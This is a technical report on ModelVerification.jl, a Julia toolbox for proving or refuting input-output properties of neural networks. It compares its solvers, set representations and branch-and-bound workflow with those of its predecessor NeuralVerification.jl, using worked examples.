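# ModelVerification.jl: a Julia toolbox for neural network verification

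## What the toolbox is for and how it grew out of NeuralVerification.jl

ModelVerification.jl is an open-source library for neural network verification, which means proving or refuting that a network maps every input in a given set to an output in a given set. Changliu Liu's Intelligent Control Lab at Carnegie Mellon University develops it in Julia, a programming language for numerical computing. The user supplies a trained network, a specification of the inputs and acceptable outputs, and a choice of algorithm, and the library tries to prove that the specification holds or find an input that violates it. Its predecessor, NeuralVerification.jl, is a teaching library that Liu wrote with colleagues at Stanford, and many of ModelVerification.jl's features address the older library's limitations.

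### The verification problem

For this purpose a neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers, x, into another, f(x). It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and passes every resulting number through an activation function. The most common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A specification has two halves, an input set X and an output set Y, and the question is whether

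f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) works through the standard example, image classification. For an image x₀ with the correct label i*, X contains every image within a distance ε of x₀, and Y contains every output in which i* scores higher than any other label. If f maps all of X into Y, no disturbance of size ε or less can change the label. For a controller, X might be a range of sensor readings and Y the commands that keep a vehicle within its limits.

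Testing can refute the property with a single bad output, but it cannot prove the property, because X contains effectively infinitely many points. If a network violates the property on one millionth of X, a million random samples will still miss the bad region about 37% of the time, and with image-sized inputs that region can be far smaller. Networks that do well on large test sets can still fail on inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly.

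An exact answer is possible in principle. Once each ReLU is fixed as on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero), the whole network becomes a linear formula plus a constant. If X and Y have flat faces, checking the property for that one pattern is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But even a tiny network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of them can never occur and a good algorithm skips most of the rest, but the worst case is still bad. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex algorithm, that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a proposed violation is easy to check, but a method that always found violations quickly could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

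So most practical algorithms give up some exactness. The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network can produce from X. An algorithm can over-approximate it with a simpler set that contains all of it and possibly more. If this over-approximation fits inside Y, the property holds. If it doesn't, the check is inconclusive, because the network may not be able to produce the points that lie outside Y.

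A toy network shows how this goes wrong. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x, and let X be the interval from −1 to 1. The reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1. An algorithm that bounds each ReLU separately puts each between 0 and 1, and so their sum between 0 and 2, because it ignores that the two ReLUs are never both positive. If Y is the interval from 0 to 1.5, the property is true but the algorithm cannot prove it. Splitting X at zero fixes this, because one ReLU is always zero on each half and the bounds become exact. The newer toolbox is built around branch and bound, which does this kind of splitting systematically.

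An algorithm is sound if the property holds whenever the algorithm returns "holds". In the definition that Liu and colleagues use, it is complete if, given enough time, it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" for a property that holds. Bounding each ReLU separately, as above, is sound but incomplete. Soundness matters more to anyone relying on the result, since an unsound "holds" gives false assurance, while incompleteness only leaves the question unanswered. In the survey's convention, however, an incomplete algorithm may return "violated" simply because its over-approximation extends outside Y, without finding an input that violates the property. The survey also leaves out floating-point rounding, so an algorithm it calls sound is not necessarily sound when run as a program.

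### NeuralVerification.jl

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) started NeuralVerification.jl in August 2018. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported in January 2019 that the group was making the code public. In May, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) presented it in *NeuralVerification.jl*, a paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Liu was at Carnegie Mellon and most of the co-authors were at Stanford. The library accompanied the survey, which puts the field's algorithms into one mathematical framework and gives a short Julia implementation of each, so that readers can compare them line by line.

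The survey sorts the algorithms into five classes. Reachability methods carry a set through the network layer by layer. ExactReach computes this set exactly as a collection of polytopes (flat-faced solids in any number of dimensions) that grows exponentially with each layer, while Ai2 reduces computation by over-approximating the set with simpler shapes. Primal optimization treats the network as a list of constraints and looks for an input that satisfies them and breaks the property. NSVerify and MIPVerify do this by using a binary variable to represent whether each ReLU is on or off. Dual optimization, as in Duality and ConvDual, replaces that problem with a relaxed one whose solution bounds the output. The relaxed problem requires less computation, but the relaxation makes the method incomplete.

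The other two classes add search. ReluVal combines search with reachability. It bounds the output, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the input range in half and tries again. Reluplex combines search with optimization, exploring on/off patterns with an extension of the simplex method for linear programs.

The library's reference documentation, SISL's *Solvers*, lists 18 algorithms. It marks six as both sound and complete (ExactReach, NSVerify, MIPVerify, BaB, Planet and Reluplex) and eleven as sound only. The entry for the remaining algorithm, Neurify, is empty.

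In the introductory notes to SISL's *NeuralVerification.jl*, the developers warn that the implementations are "pedagogical in nature, and so may not perform optimally". They add that Ai2, ExactReach and Duality did not work on high-dimensional inputs such as images. This is a serious gap, since the survey itself introduces the problem with the example of image classifiers. The worked example in the notes uses a small network with a single input. BaB checks whether the network maps the interval from −1 to 1 into the interval from −1 to 70, and returns "violated" with the input 1.0 as a counterexample.

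### What the successor changed

In Intelligent Control Lab's documentation for *ModelVerification.jl*, the developers write that the toolbox "significantly extends and improves" its predecessor, NeuralVerification.jl. The most basic change is in the kinds of networks it can represent. NeuralVerification.jl stored a network as a list of layers, each with a weight matrix, a constant vector and an activation function. That format cannot represent a residual network, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so the computation forks and rejoins. ModelVerification.jl converts each model into a computational graph, which can represent the fork. The developers list feedforward, convolutional and residual networks as supported, along with NeuralODEs, in which the network defines a differential equation and the output is the solution at some later time. NeuralODEs need entirely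 different methods because they have no finite stack of layers through which to propagate a set of inputs.

Images get their own kind of set. The survey flattens every input into a vector. The new toolbox can instead describe a set of images as

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is a central image, the v's are "generator" images that give the directions in which it may vary, and the α's are numbers that must obey some linear constraints. This is an ImageStar; a simpler version, ImageZono, drops the linear constraints and lets each α vary within a fixed range. The program stores c and the v's with their height, width and colour channels intact. Convolution is a linear operation, so the program can apply it to the central image and to each generator separately and obtain the new set with no loss of precision. Over-approximation enters only at the activation functions.

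The new toolbox also uses one pipeline for all its algorithms. In the old library, each algorithm had its own procedure. For example, ReluVal had its own settings for tree search, and BaB had its own rule for splitting the input. In the new toolbox, the user chooses a search method, a splitting method and a solver (the toolbox's term for the method that propagates sets or bounds through the network) separately. BaB, short for branch and bound, is no longer listed as an algorithm, but the solvers now run within a branch-and-bound procedure.

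Support for graphics processors (GPUs) is a more limited gain. The CROWN solver can optionally run on a GPU. GPUs help most when a solver processes subproblems in batches, and the developers' solver reference, Intelligent Control Lab's *Solvers*, puts only CROWN and Beta-CROWN in that category. The other four solvers are sequential. In 2024 the developers still listed more GPU-friendly code as future work.

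Surprisingly little of the old catalogue has an entry in the new reference:

| Class of method | NeuralVerification.jl | Documented solvers in ModelVerification.jl |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | ExactReach, Ai2, MaxSens | ExactReach, Ai2, ImageStar, ImageZono |
| Primal optimization | NSVerify, MIPVerify, ILP | none |
| Dual optimization | Duality, ConvDual, Certify | none |
| Search and reachability | ReluVal, Neurify, FastLin, FastLip, DLV | CROWN, Beta-CROWN |
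| Search and optimization | Sherlock, BaB, Planet, Reluplex | none |

The survey classifies CROWN under search and reachability. This report places ImageStar, ImageZono and Beta-CROWN by analogy, and Beta-CROWN could reasonably go in the dual row too.

Only ExactReach and Ai2 appear in both libraries, and Ai2 can now also use the star set as its shape. The developers may not have dropped the older library's other sixteen algorithms, because the new reference is incomplete. Their paper also lists MN-BaB and a NeuralODE method, and neither has an entry. Still, anyone who wants Reluplex or a mixed-integer method will probably need the older library or the original authors' code. Of the six algorithms that SISL marks as complete, only ExactReach has an entry in the new reference. It does not scale to large networks, so a complete answer for those depends on splitting the problem.

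The new toolbox also makes results easier to interpret. With Ai2 and the image-based solvers, it returns "violated" only when it has found an actual input that breaks the property. If the over-approximation merely extends outside Y, the toolbox returns "unknown".

### The case for another toolbox

Good verification tools already existed by 2024, but the developers justified the new toolbox by pointing to gaps in two of them. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a repeated winner of the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), did not support NeuralODEs. NNV 2.0, from a group at Vanderbilt University, did, but the developers said it did not support residual networks. A user who needed to verify both kinds of network would have to use Python for the first tool and MATLAB for the second.

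The point about NeuralODEs has some outside support. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) surveys the tools that can analyse such networks, and its table includes NNV 2.0 and ModelVerification.jl but not alpha-beta-CROWN, though absence from a table is weak evidence.

The claim about residual networks is weaker. The developers' own comparison table lists NNV 2.0 as supporting general computation graphs, which include residual networks. They may have meant that NNV 2.0 had no ready-made way to handle residual networks, but the claim as written is hard to reconcile with the table. The argument about programming languages has some merit, though the developers' solution adds a third language, Julia. They planned a Python interface for people who do not know Julia, and their documentation describes it as still in development.

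The remaining case for ModelVerification.jl is narrower than the front page's "only cutting-edge toolbox", but easier to defend. It is a single library that covers all four kinds of network and lets the user swap algorithms while keeping the rest of the set-up. However, Sayed and colleagues classify it as having no iterative refinement for NeuralODEs, meaning that it computes one over-approximation and stops, without splitting the input set to tighten the result. They had an interest in making this distinction, because they were introducing a rival tool whose main selling point is that refinement. But if they are right, the splitting that rescues the toy example above is unavailable for NeuralODEs, the network type that most clearly sets the toolbox apart from alpha-beta-CROWN.

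### Publication record

The developers first described the toolbox in an arXiv preprint in June 2024. A revised paper followed in July 2025 at CAV, the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (pages 395–408 of the proceedings). Boeing paid for part of the work, and the University of Verona's doctoral school contributed travel grants. The project's credits, in Intelligent Control Lab's *About* (2024), list Liu and Tianhao Wei as developers and Luca Marzari and Kai Yun as contributors. The credits date from August 2024, eleven months before the conference, which may explain some of the missing entries.

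Between the two papers, on April 13, 2025, the Intelligent Control Lab deposited the code as *intelligent-control-lab/ModelVerification.jl* (2025) for the conference's reviewers to examine. That archive is the better starting point for rerunning the published experiments, because the main version of the library may have changed since then.

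## Setting up a verification run

### Installation and maintenance

Users install ModelVerification.jl by giving Julia's package manager the address of the project's GitHub repository. The Intelligent Control Lab asks for Julia 1.5 or later, but that minimum is probably out of date. Julia 1.5 came out in 2020, and the developers' setup instructions show a Julia 1.9 prompt, so 1.9 is a safer starting point.

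The project does not look very active. The latest dated snapshot of the code appears to be the April 2025 archive for the CAV reviewers, which the Intelligent Control Lab made from a separate branch of the repository. In May 2026, the lab's documentation still had a build date of August 16, 2024. The developers may have changed the code since then without a new release, but users will probably have to solve some problems on their own.

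ModelVerification.jl has no finished Python interface. In the June 2024 version of the paper, Intelligent Control Lab described a compiled library that Python programs could call directly. In March 2026, the lab's page for it, *Python Interface* (2024), still contained only the words "TO-BE-DEVELOPED". Python users therefore have to export the trained network to ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and write a few lines of Julia.

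### The quickstart

The documentation's first example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each and one output. The property is that every input between −2.5 and 2.5 gives an output between 18.5 and 114.5. Slightly condensed, the program is:

```julia
using ModelVerification, Flux, LazySets
net = ModelVerification.build_flux_model("models/small_nnet.onnx")
X = Hyperrectangle(low = [-2.5], high = [2.5])
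Y = Hyperrectangle(low = [18.5], high = [114.5])
result = verify(BFS(max_iter=100, batch_size=1), Bisect(1),
                Crown(false, true, true), Problem(net, X, Y))
println(result.status)
```

The first line loads the toolbox along with Flux, a machine-learning library, and LazySets, a library for geometric sets. The second line converts the ONNX file into a Flux model. `Hyperrectangle` makes a box, which in one dimension is an interval. `Problem` combines the network with X and Y to define what to prove. The other three arguments of `verify` determine how to prove it.

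`BFS`, short for breadth-first search, sets the order in which the toolbox works through pieces of the problem. Its `max_iter` limits the number of rounds, and `batch_size` is the number of pieces per round. According to Intelligent Control Lab's *Branching*, a batch size above 1 makes the toolbox use the GPU. The toolbox supports only BFS, though the documentation also mentions depth-first search.

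`Bisect(1)` cuts an undecided input box in half once. The main alternative, `BaBSR`, picks a ReLU to split on instead, giving one subproblem where that ReLU is active and another where it is inactive. The solver is `Crown`, whose three settings disable GPU use and enable both lower and upper bounds.

The program prints `holds`. The developers set Y to exactly the range of outputs they expected. Changing 114.5 to 100 makes the property false, which is a quick way to confirm that a new installation does not return `holds` for everything.

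### The branch-and-bound loop

Inside `verify`, the program keeps a list of branches, the pieces of the problem that it has not yet settled. The list normally starts with one branch, the whole input set. As the developers explain in Intelligent Control Lab's *Flow*, each round then goes as follows:

1. The program takes a branch (or a batch of them) from the list and prepares its starting bounds in the form that the solver needs.
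2. It propagates these bounds through the network, one operation at a time.
3. It processes the resulting bounds. Ai2 needs nothing further here, while the CROWN solvers do some extra calculation.
4. It checks whether the bounds lie inside Y.
5. If they do, it closes the branch. If it has established a violation, it ends the whole run. Otherwise it splits the branch and adds the parts to the list.

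When the list is empty, the result is "holds". If branches remain after `max_iter` rounds, the result is "unknown".

A solver that bounds each ReLU separately needs three rounds to verify the absolute-value network from the previous section. The first round, on the whole interval, is inconclusive. The next two each check one half of the interval, split at zero. With `max_iter=2`, the same run would return "unknown", even though the property is true.

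More generally, if every cut makes two branches and each round handles one branch, a proof that ends with n pieces takes 2n − 1 rounds. The quickstart's limit of 100 rounds therefore allows at most 50 final pieces, which is plenty for a single input. But with ten inputs, halving every range once gives 1,024 pieces, and an image would give far more. Splitting on ReLUs is usually more sensible in such cases.

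All the solvers can share this loop because Julia has multiple dispatch, which lets several versions of a function share a name and selects one based on the types of all the arguments. When the loop calls `check_inclusion`, for example, Julia runs the version for the user's chosen solver. Intelligent Control Lab also provides separate versions for different kinds of Y. In the propagation step, the choice depends on both the solver and the network operation, according to Intelligent Control Lab's documentation. A developer can therefore add a solver by writing its versions of these functions, without changing the loop. But the run can stop with an error if nobody has written a version for some combination of solver and layer.

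NeuralODEs use the same call. In the paper's example, Intelligent Control Lab changes the solver to `ODETaylor(t_span=1.0)`, where `t_span` is the length of time to follow the differential equation, and `Problem` to `ODEProblem`. The example still passes a bisection method to `verify`. This seems to conflict with Sayed and colleagues' classification, which lists the toolbox as having no iterative refinement for NeuralODEs. A user who depends on splitting for NeuralODEs should test that it happens.

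### Describing the inputs and outputs

A box is enough when each input varies independently. Intelligent Control Lab's *Input-Output Specification* defines several other sets:

| Set | Points it contains | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Box | c − r ≤ x ≤ c + r, coordinate by coordinate | separate ranges for several sensors |
| Half-space | aᵀx ≤ b | one limit on a weighted sum |
| Polytope | Ax ≤ b | several such limits at once |
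| Zonotope | x = c + α₁r₁ + … + αₗrₗ, with each α between −1 and 1 | readings that rise and fall together |
| Star set | the same sum, with linear constraints Cα ≤ d | related readings with extra limits |
| Complement | everything outside a given polytope | outputs that must avoid an unsafe region |

Shapes more flexible than a box can exclude combinations of inputs that never occur. If two sensors always drift together, a box includes cases where one reads high and the other low, and the network may fail on those impossible cases. However, `Bisect` converts any other input shape to a box before cutting it. If that box encloses the original shape, as it must for a proof to be valid, the program may find a violation in a corner the user meant to exclude. Any counterexample is therefore worth checking against the original input set X.

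For a classifier, the function `classification_spec` builds Y from the number of labels and the correct label. Y requires that no other label score higher than the correct one, so a tie is allowed.

The complement is useful when it is easier to describe what must not happen. If a controller may give any command outside a dangerous range, the acceptable commands lie on both sides of that range, and no single polytope can describe them. The solver can instead try to show that the reachable set avoids the dangerous range. For Ai2, the program first puts a box around the reachable set, which somewhat overestimates it. It looks for violations only at the centre of the input set. Splitting helps with both problems, because smaller branches have tighter boxes and each has a new centre to test.

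The paper also lists support for VNN-LIB, the text format VNN-COMP uses for its properties. These files usually describe the outputs that violate the property, so anyone translating one by hand should set Y to the complement of that region. Otherwise, the verifier will check whether all the outputs are violations.

For images, the toolbox adds a set called ImageConvexHull. The user supplies seed images x₁, …, xₙ, and the set contains every blend

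λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ,

where no λ is negative and together they add up to 1. In the paper, Intelligent Control Lab recommends this for occlusion, rain, fog and shadow. Whether it is suitable depends on how closely blending resembles the real disturbance. Even fog is a fairly good match, since thickening fog fades the whole picture towards grey.

An input set built from an original image and a copy with a black block over part of it contains only the straight line between the two images. Along that line, the block fades in from invisible to solid black but stays in the same place. A "holds" result therefore does not cover the block in any other position, so this kind of set is a bad match for an object that could be anywhere in the picture.

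A 6 × 6 block, the size used in the published occlusion test, has 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image. A user could put the original and all 729 occluded copies into one ImageConvexHull, but this would also include pictures with hundreds of faint blocks, and the network might fail only on those. Checking 729 separate lines takes more runs, but each is a much smaller problem and the results are easier to interpret.

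The set also restricts the choice of solver. ImageStar and ImageZono accept only an ImageConvexHull. Ai2 accepts boxes, polytopes, zonotopes and star sets, and the CROWN solvers accept all of these as well as convex hulls. A box with a CROWN solver is the simplest way to let every pixel vary independently.

### Reading the result

The status is normally `:holds`, `:violated` or `:unknown`. One passage in the documentation has `:verified` instead of `:holds`, but the developers' description in Intelligent Control Lab's *Problem Outline* shows that the toolbox's validation function rejects `:verified`. A script should test for `:holds` and allow for `:timeout`, which `verify` returns after 24 hours unless the user sets another limit.

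**Holds** means the program closed every branch. The result applies only to the network, X, and Y specified in the `Problem`, so the next step is to check that they match the real system. Trying a larger X then gives some idea of the safety margin.

A **violated** result should come with a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. The user should run this input through the original network, outside the toolbox, to confirm the failure. If it is real and the input could occur in practice, the network needs retraining or a safeguard. If the input could never occur, X is too broad.

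The documentation is inconsistent about when the program returns "violated". According to the solver reference, the program must have found a counterexample, but according to *Flow*, the output bounds must lie entirely outside Y. Either would refute the property, but only the first gives the user an input to examine. The documentation lists only a basic result, with no counterexample, for the CROWN solvers, so a user who gets "violated" from the quickstart's solver may need to run a separate attack to find a specific failure.

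**Unknown** can mean that the bounds were too loose or that the rounds ran out. The user can try an attack next, since it takes little compute and any violation it finds would show that the property does not hold. If it finds none, the user can raise `max_iter`, change the splitting method or try a tighter solver. More rounds will not always help. For example, the entry for bisecting an ImageStar in Intelligent Control Lab reads only "TO-BE-IMPLEMENTED".

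The toolbox may also be able to give a partial answer. With `search_adv_bound=true`, it shrinks or enlarges the input set by binary search, to a precision of 0.001 by default, and reports the largest version it can verify. The search function inside `verify` can also calculate what share of the input set it has proved safe. This is useful for planning further work, but the unproved share may contain unsafe inputs.

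### Attacks, enumeration and pictures

Intelligent Control Lab's *Attacks* describes three ways to search for a bad input using the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point and takes 100 such steps by default. Auto-PGD also adjusts the step size as it goes.

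PGD keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but its default radius ε is 10. If the radius applies to each pixel, as the description suggests, it doesn't limit the attack, which could turn the image into a completely different one. A user testing robustness to small disturbances therefore has to set ε explicitly.

The toolbox is also meant to enumerate unsafe regions, which would show where a network fails across the whole input set and which parts need repair. Intelligent Control Lab presents this as an existing feature in the paper but lists the corresponding result type as "to-be-supported", so it would be unwise to plan a project that depends on it.

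Layer-by-layer pictures show how uncertainty spreads through the network. The paper's example perturbs the bottom left corner of a handwritten "5" and shows, for several layers, the centre of the reachable set and a heat map of how widely each value can vary. These pictures can help a user see where the bounds become loose, but they are not part of the proof.

### What can go wrong

The most serious mistake is a specification that misses the real hazard, as with the block that never moves. Mistakes with units are also common. If a program divides pixel values by 255 before passing them to the network, a disturbance of 8 brightness levels is about 0.031 in the network's units, and entering 8 would make X far too large.

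The network may also contain layers or activation functions that the toolbox cannot handle. The paper lists fully connected, convolutional, pooling and batch-normalization layers, as well as skip connections and parallel branches, but not recurrent or attention layers. Support also varies by solver. For example, the paper lists the sigmoid and tanh activation functions, but the documentation for ExactReach and Ai2 covers only ReLU networks.

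Conversion errors are harder to notice, because the program may go on to verify the wrong network. The toolbox can also read .nnet, an older file format, but according to Intelligent Control Lab's *Network*, the function that reads these files assumes that every hidden layer uses ReLUs, so it would misread a network with tanh layers. The function that writes these files does not check its inputs either. Building a `Problem` carries a similar risk. It accepts an ONNX file, a Flux model or both, and if a user supplies both, they need to be the same network.

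A simple precaution is to run a few hundred inputs through the original and converted networks and compare the outputs. Large differences point to a conversion error. Tiny differences are normal rounding error, but they can still matter if the proof holds by a very small margin, as in the quickstart.

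## Choosing a solver

The solvers in ModelVerification.jl differ mainly in how they treat an undecided ReLU, one whose input could be either negative or positive. A ReLU that is always on or always off is easy to handle, but an undecided one bends the set of possible values. A solver can either represent the bent set exactly, which takes a lot of computation, or enclose it in a simpler shape.

The absolute-value network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Both of its ReLUs are undecided, and its true outputs range from 0 to 1.

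### ExactReach

ExactReach keeps a list of polytopes whose union is exactly the reachable set. A linear layer turns each polytope into another polytope. At a ReLU layer, ExactReach cuts each polytope wherever some ReLU's input is zero, so that every ReLU is either on or off throughout a piece. In each piece, it then sets the coordinates of the ReLUs that are off to zero.

In the example, the two ReLUs receive x and −x, so their possible inputs form a line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). ExactReach cuts this segment at the origin. The ReLUs map one half to the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and the other half to the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Adding the two coordinates gives the correct range of 0 to 1 on each half.

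The method is sound and complete for networks with ReLU or linear activations, and it needs no branch and bound. Its weakness is the number of pieces it can produce, because a layer of n ReLUs has 2ⁿ on/off patterns and each piece can split again at the next layer. In Intelligent Control Lab's *Propagation*, the developers require the set entering a ReLU layer to have fewer than 30 dimensions; 29 dimensions allow about 537 million patterns. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 50 ReLUs in each hidden layer, which exceeds this limit.

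When ExactReach returns "violated", it doesn't provide an input that causes the failure. The failure is still real, rounding error aside, because the reachable set contains only outputs the network can produce from the input set.

### Ai2

Ai2 carries a single shape through the network and enlarges it when necessary to contain all the outputs of the nonlinear activations. The user chooses the shape: `Box` for boxes, `Ai2z` for zonotopes, `Ai2s` for star sets or `Ai2h` for polytopes. The "h" stands for the half-spaces that define a polytope, not for "hyperrectangle". `Ai2()` defaults to zonotopes.

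A **box** stores one range per value. This takes very little computation, but a box cannot record that two values are related, which is why it gives 0 to 2 in the example.

A **zonotope** does record such relations, because several values can share the same α. For an undecided ReLU whose input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, the standard rule is to replace ReLU(z) with

λz + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −λl/2 and e is a new parameter between −1 and 1.

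Each undecided ReLU therefore adds one generator to the zonotope. In the example, λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, so the two ReLUs become x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4. The x terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/4, which lies between 0 and 1.

Boxes are sometimes tighter than zonotopes. For the even simpler network y = ReLU(x), the same rule allows outputs down to −1/2, though a ReLU never returns a negative number. A box gives the correct range, 0 to 1.

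A **star set** avoids this problem by adding constraints. It represents each undecided ReLU's output with a new parameter, which must be at least 0, at least z and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). On a graph of output against input, these limits form a triangle with half the area of the zonotope's parallelogram. No convex shape can enclose a single ReLU more tightly. But finding the range of a value now requires solving linear programs, whereas a zonotope only requires adding up the absolute values of its generators.

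With **polytopes**, Ai2 splits the set as ExactReach does, then joins the pieces into one convex polytope. In the example, the two segments become a triangle, and the sum again lies between 0 and 1. Intelligent Control Lab describes polytopes as potentially the most precise and least scalable choice, boxes as the opposite, and zonotopes and stars as similar to each other.

Ai2 is sound but incomplete whichever shape it uses, and the documentation covers only ReLU networks. Zonotopes are a sensible default. Boxes are mostly useful for a quick first check, or when the input set is so small that few ReLUs remain undecided.

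### ImageStar and ImageZono

ImageStar and ImageZono are the star-set and zonotope methods for images. The program applies convolutions exactly, to the central image and the generators. Batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each channel, is also exact. At a ReLU layer, the program flattens the image set into an ordinary star set or zonotope, applies the corresponding ReLU rule and restores the image format. Both methods are therefore sound but incomplete, like their Ai2 counterparts.

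ImageStar and ImageZono can represent different input sets when there are more than two seed images. For example, the seeds might be a photograph and two copies of it, each with a black block in a different place. ImageStar can represent exactly the blends of these three images because it can require the weights on the two copies to add up to no more than 1. ImageZono can't impose this constraint, so the natural zonotope around the three images also contains a picture with both blocks fully black, and the network might fail only on that picture. With two seed images, the set is a line segment, which both methods represent exactly.

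Intelligent Control Lab describes ImageStar as "less conservative and faster than ImageZono", citing the 2020 paper that introduced ImageStars. ImageStar is less conservative because it bounds ReLU with a triangle, which is tighter than ImageZono's parallelogram. The speed claim is harder to accept for this toolbox, because finding the exact range of every value in a star set normally takes two linear programs per value, or 32,768 for a single 32 × 32 layer with 16 channels.

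The developers used ImageZono for their own test on residual networks. They don't explain why in the paper, but the most likely reason is speed. Each input set in the test was probably a line between an image and one occluded copy, in which case ImageZono would also have lost no precision at the input. Users who want a compromise between speed and precision can set ImageStar's `pre_bound_method`, which lets another solver estimate the ranges before each ReLU. A fast estimate should let ImageStar skip many of the linear programs, with some loss of precision.

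Where two branches of a residual network rejoin, the program concatenates their generators, according to Intelligent Control Lab. If the code does exactly this, it treats the branches as unrelated even though both depend on the same input. The result is still sound but can be very loose. For example, a small residual network could compute the absolute value of x as x + 2·ReLU(−x) by passing x around the ReLU. For x between −1 and 1, a zonotope that keeps the branches linked gives the correct range, 0 to 1. Treating the branches as unrelated widens the range to −2 to 3, which is worse than the −1 to 3 from plain boxes. ImageStar would have the same problem, though its tighter ReLU rule would limit the range to −1 to 3.

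### The CROWN family

CROWN encloses each value between two linear functions of the network's input. For an undecided ReLU it uses

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the graph. Once the program has linear functions below and above the output, it can easily find their limits over a box. For the lower limit, it takes the smallest value of every input with a positive coefficient and the largest value of every input with a negative coefficient.

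In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. If both ReLUs have the same slope a, the lower lines are ax and −ax, which add up to 0, so CROWN finds the correct range without splitting.

The slope matters more when the input range is lopsided. The original CROWN sets a to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small. If x runs from −1 to 2, this rule gives the two ReLUs slopes of 1 and 0. The lower bound on y is then x, which can be as low as −1, though the true minimum of y is 0.

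**Alpha-CROWN** fixes this by adjusting the slopes to get the best final bound. Here, equal slopes give a lower bound of 0. The solver adjusts the slopes in many small steps, each requiring another pass through the network. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound is sound even if the solver stops early.

**Beta-CROWN** is for branches that come from splitting on a ReLU. Suppose x is between −1 and 1 again, and the first ReLU is on in this branch, so x ≥ 0. The network is now y = x + ReLU(−x). With a slope of 0 for the remaining ReLU, the lower bound is x. The program still minimizes this bound over the original interval, so it gets −1. Beta-CROWN subtracts βx, where the multiplier β is zero or positive. Since βx is never negative on this branch, x − βx is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 it equals 0 everywhere, which is the true minimum of y on this branch.

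Splitting every undecided ReLU eventually leaves only linear pieces, so beta-CROWN with branch and bound can be complete if the optimization is good enough, though it can take exponentially many branches. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang et al., 2021) compares the method with verifiers based on semidefinite programming, a slow optimization technique that usually gives the tightest bounds. Beta-CROWN proved more cases in about a thousandth of the time. These results are for the paper's own code, and the Julia version may not match them.

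`Crown` warrants caution because the solver reference classifies it as a forward method and only `BetaCrown` as backward. The documentation of auto_LiRPA, a Python library for computing such bounds, lists CROWN as a backward method, meaning that it starts at the output and replaces each ReLU with a line until only the network's inputs remain. Intelligent Control Lab also calls CROWN a backward method in one place.

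The direction in which a solver propagates bounds can affect how tight they are. Suppose a network sends s = ReLU(x) down two paths and subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. A backward method cancels the two copies of s before replacing either with a line, and gets exactly 0. A forward method subtracts the lower line on one path from the upper line on the other, and can get an upper bound of 1.

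Intelligent Control Lab documents two ways for `Crown` to handle convolutional layers. One keeps the linear functions, and the other first reduces those functions to ranges, which loses the relations between values, as a box does. A user who gets surprisingly loose bounds from a convolutional network should check which version ran.

### The example under each solver

The following ranges come from the rules above, with no splitting. Stars and alpha-CROWN do best among the approximate methods.

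| Method | x from −1 to 1 | x from −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ExactReach | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Ai2 with boxes | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Ai2 with zonotopes | 0 to 1 | −1/3 to 2 |
| Ai2 with stars | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| CROWN, original slopes | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| Alpha-CROWN | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Every method except boxes proves this in one round, and boxes need one split at zero, as before.

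Changing the limit to 0.9 makes the property false. ExactReach returns "violated" at once. Ai2 checks for a violation only at the centre of each branch. The first centre is x = 0, where y is 0. In the branches nearest to 1, the next centres are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, all within the limit. The fourth bisection gives a centre of 0.9375, which violates the property. The same happens on the negative side.

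With one branch per round, breadth-first search reaches the first such branch in round 12. If limited to 10 rounds, the search would return "unknown" for a property that fails on a tenth of the input set. Tighter shapes don't help, because the bounds are already exact after the first split.

An attack would probably be much quicker. The `verify` function has a setting for the number of attack restarts (100 by default), but Intelligent Control Lab does not explain when the attack runs. If it starts from random inputs, the chance that all 100 starting points miss the bad tenth is about 0.003%. Running a separate attack first is safer than relying on the built-in one.

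### NeuralODEs

A NeuralODE with network g defines the differential equation dx/dt = g(x), and the solver has to follow every possible starting value of x through time.

The method in the toolbox's paper uses Taylor models. *TaylorModels.jl* (Benet, Forets and colleagues, 2019) describes a Taylor model of a function as a polynomial p and a remainder interval Δ that must contain the difference between the function and p throughout the chosen domain. To follow a differential equation, a program typically divides the time span into short steps. For each step, it computes a polynomial in time and the starting value, then finds an interval that provably contains the error. The set at the end of one step is the starting set for the next.

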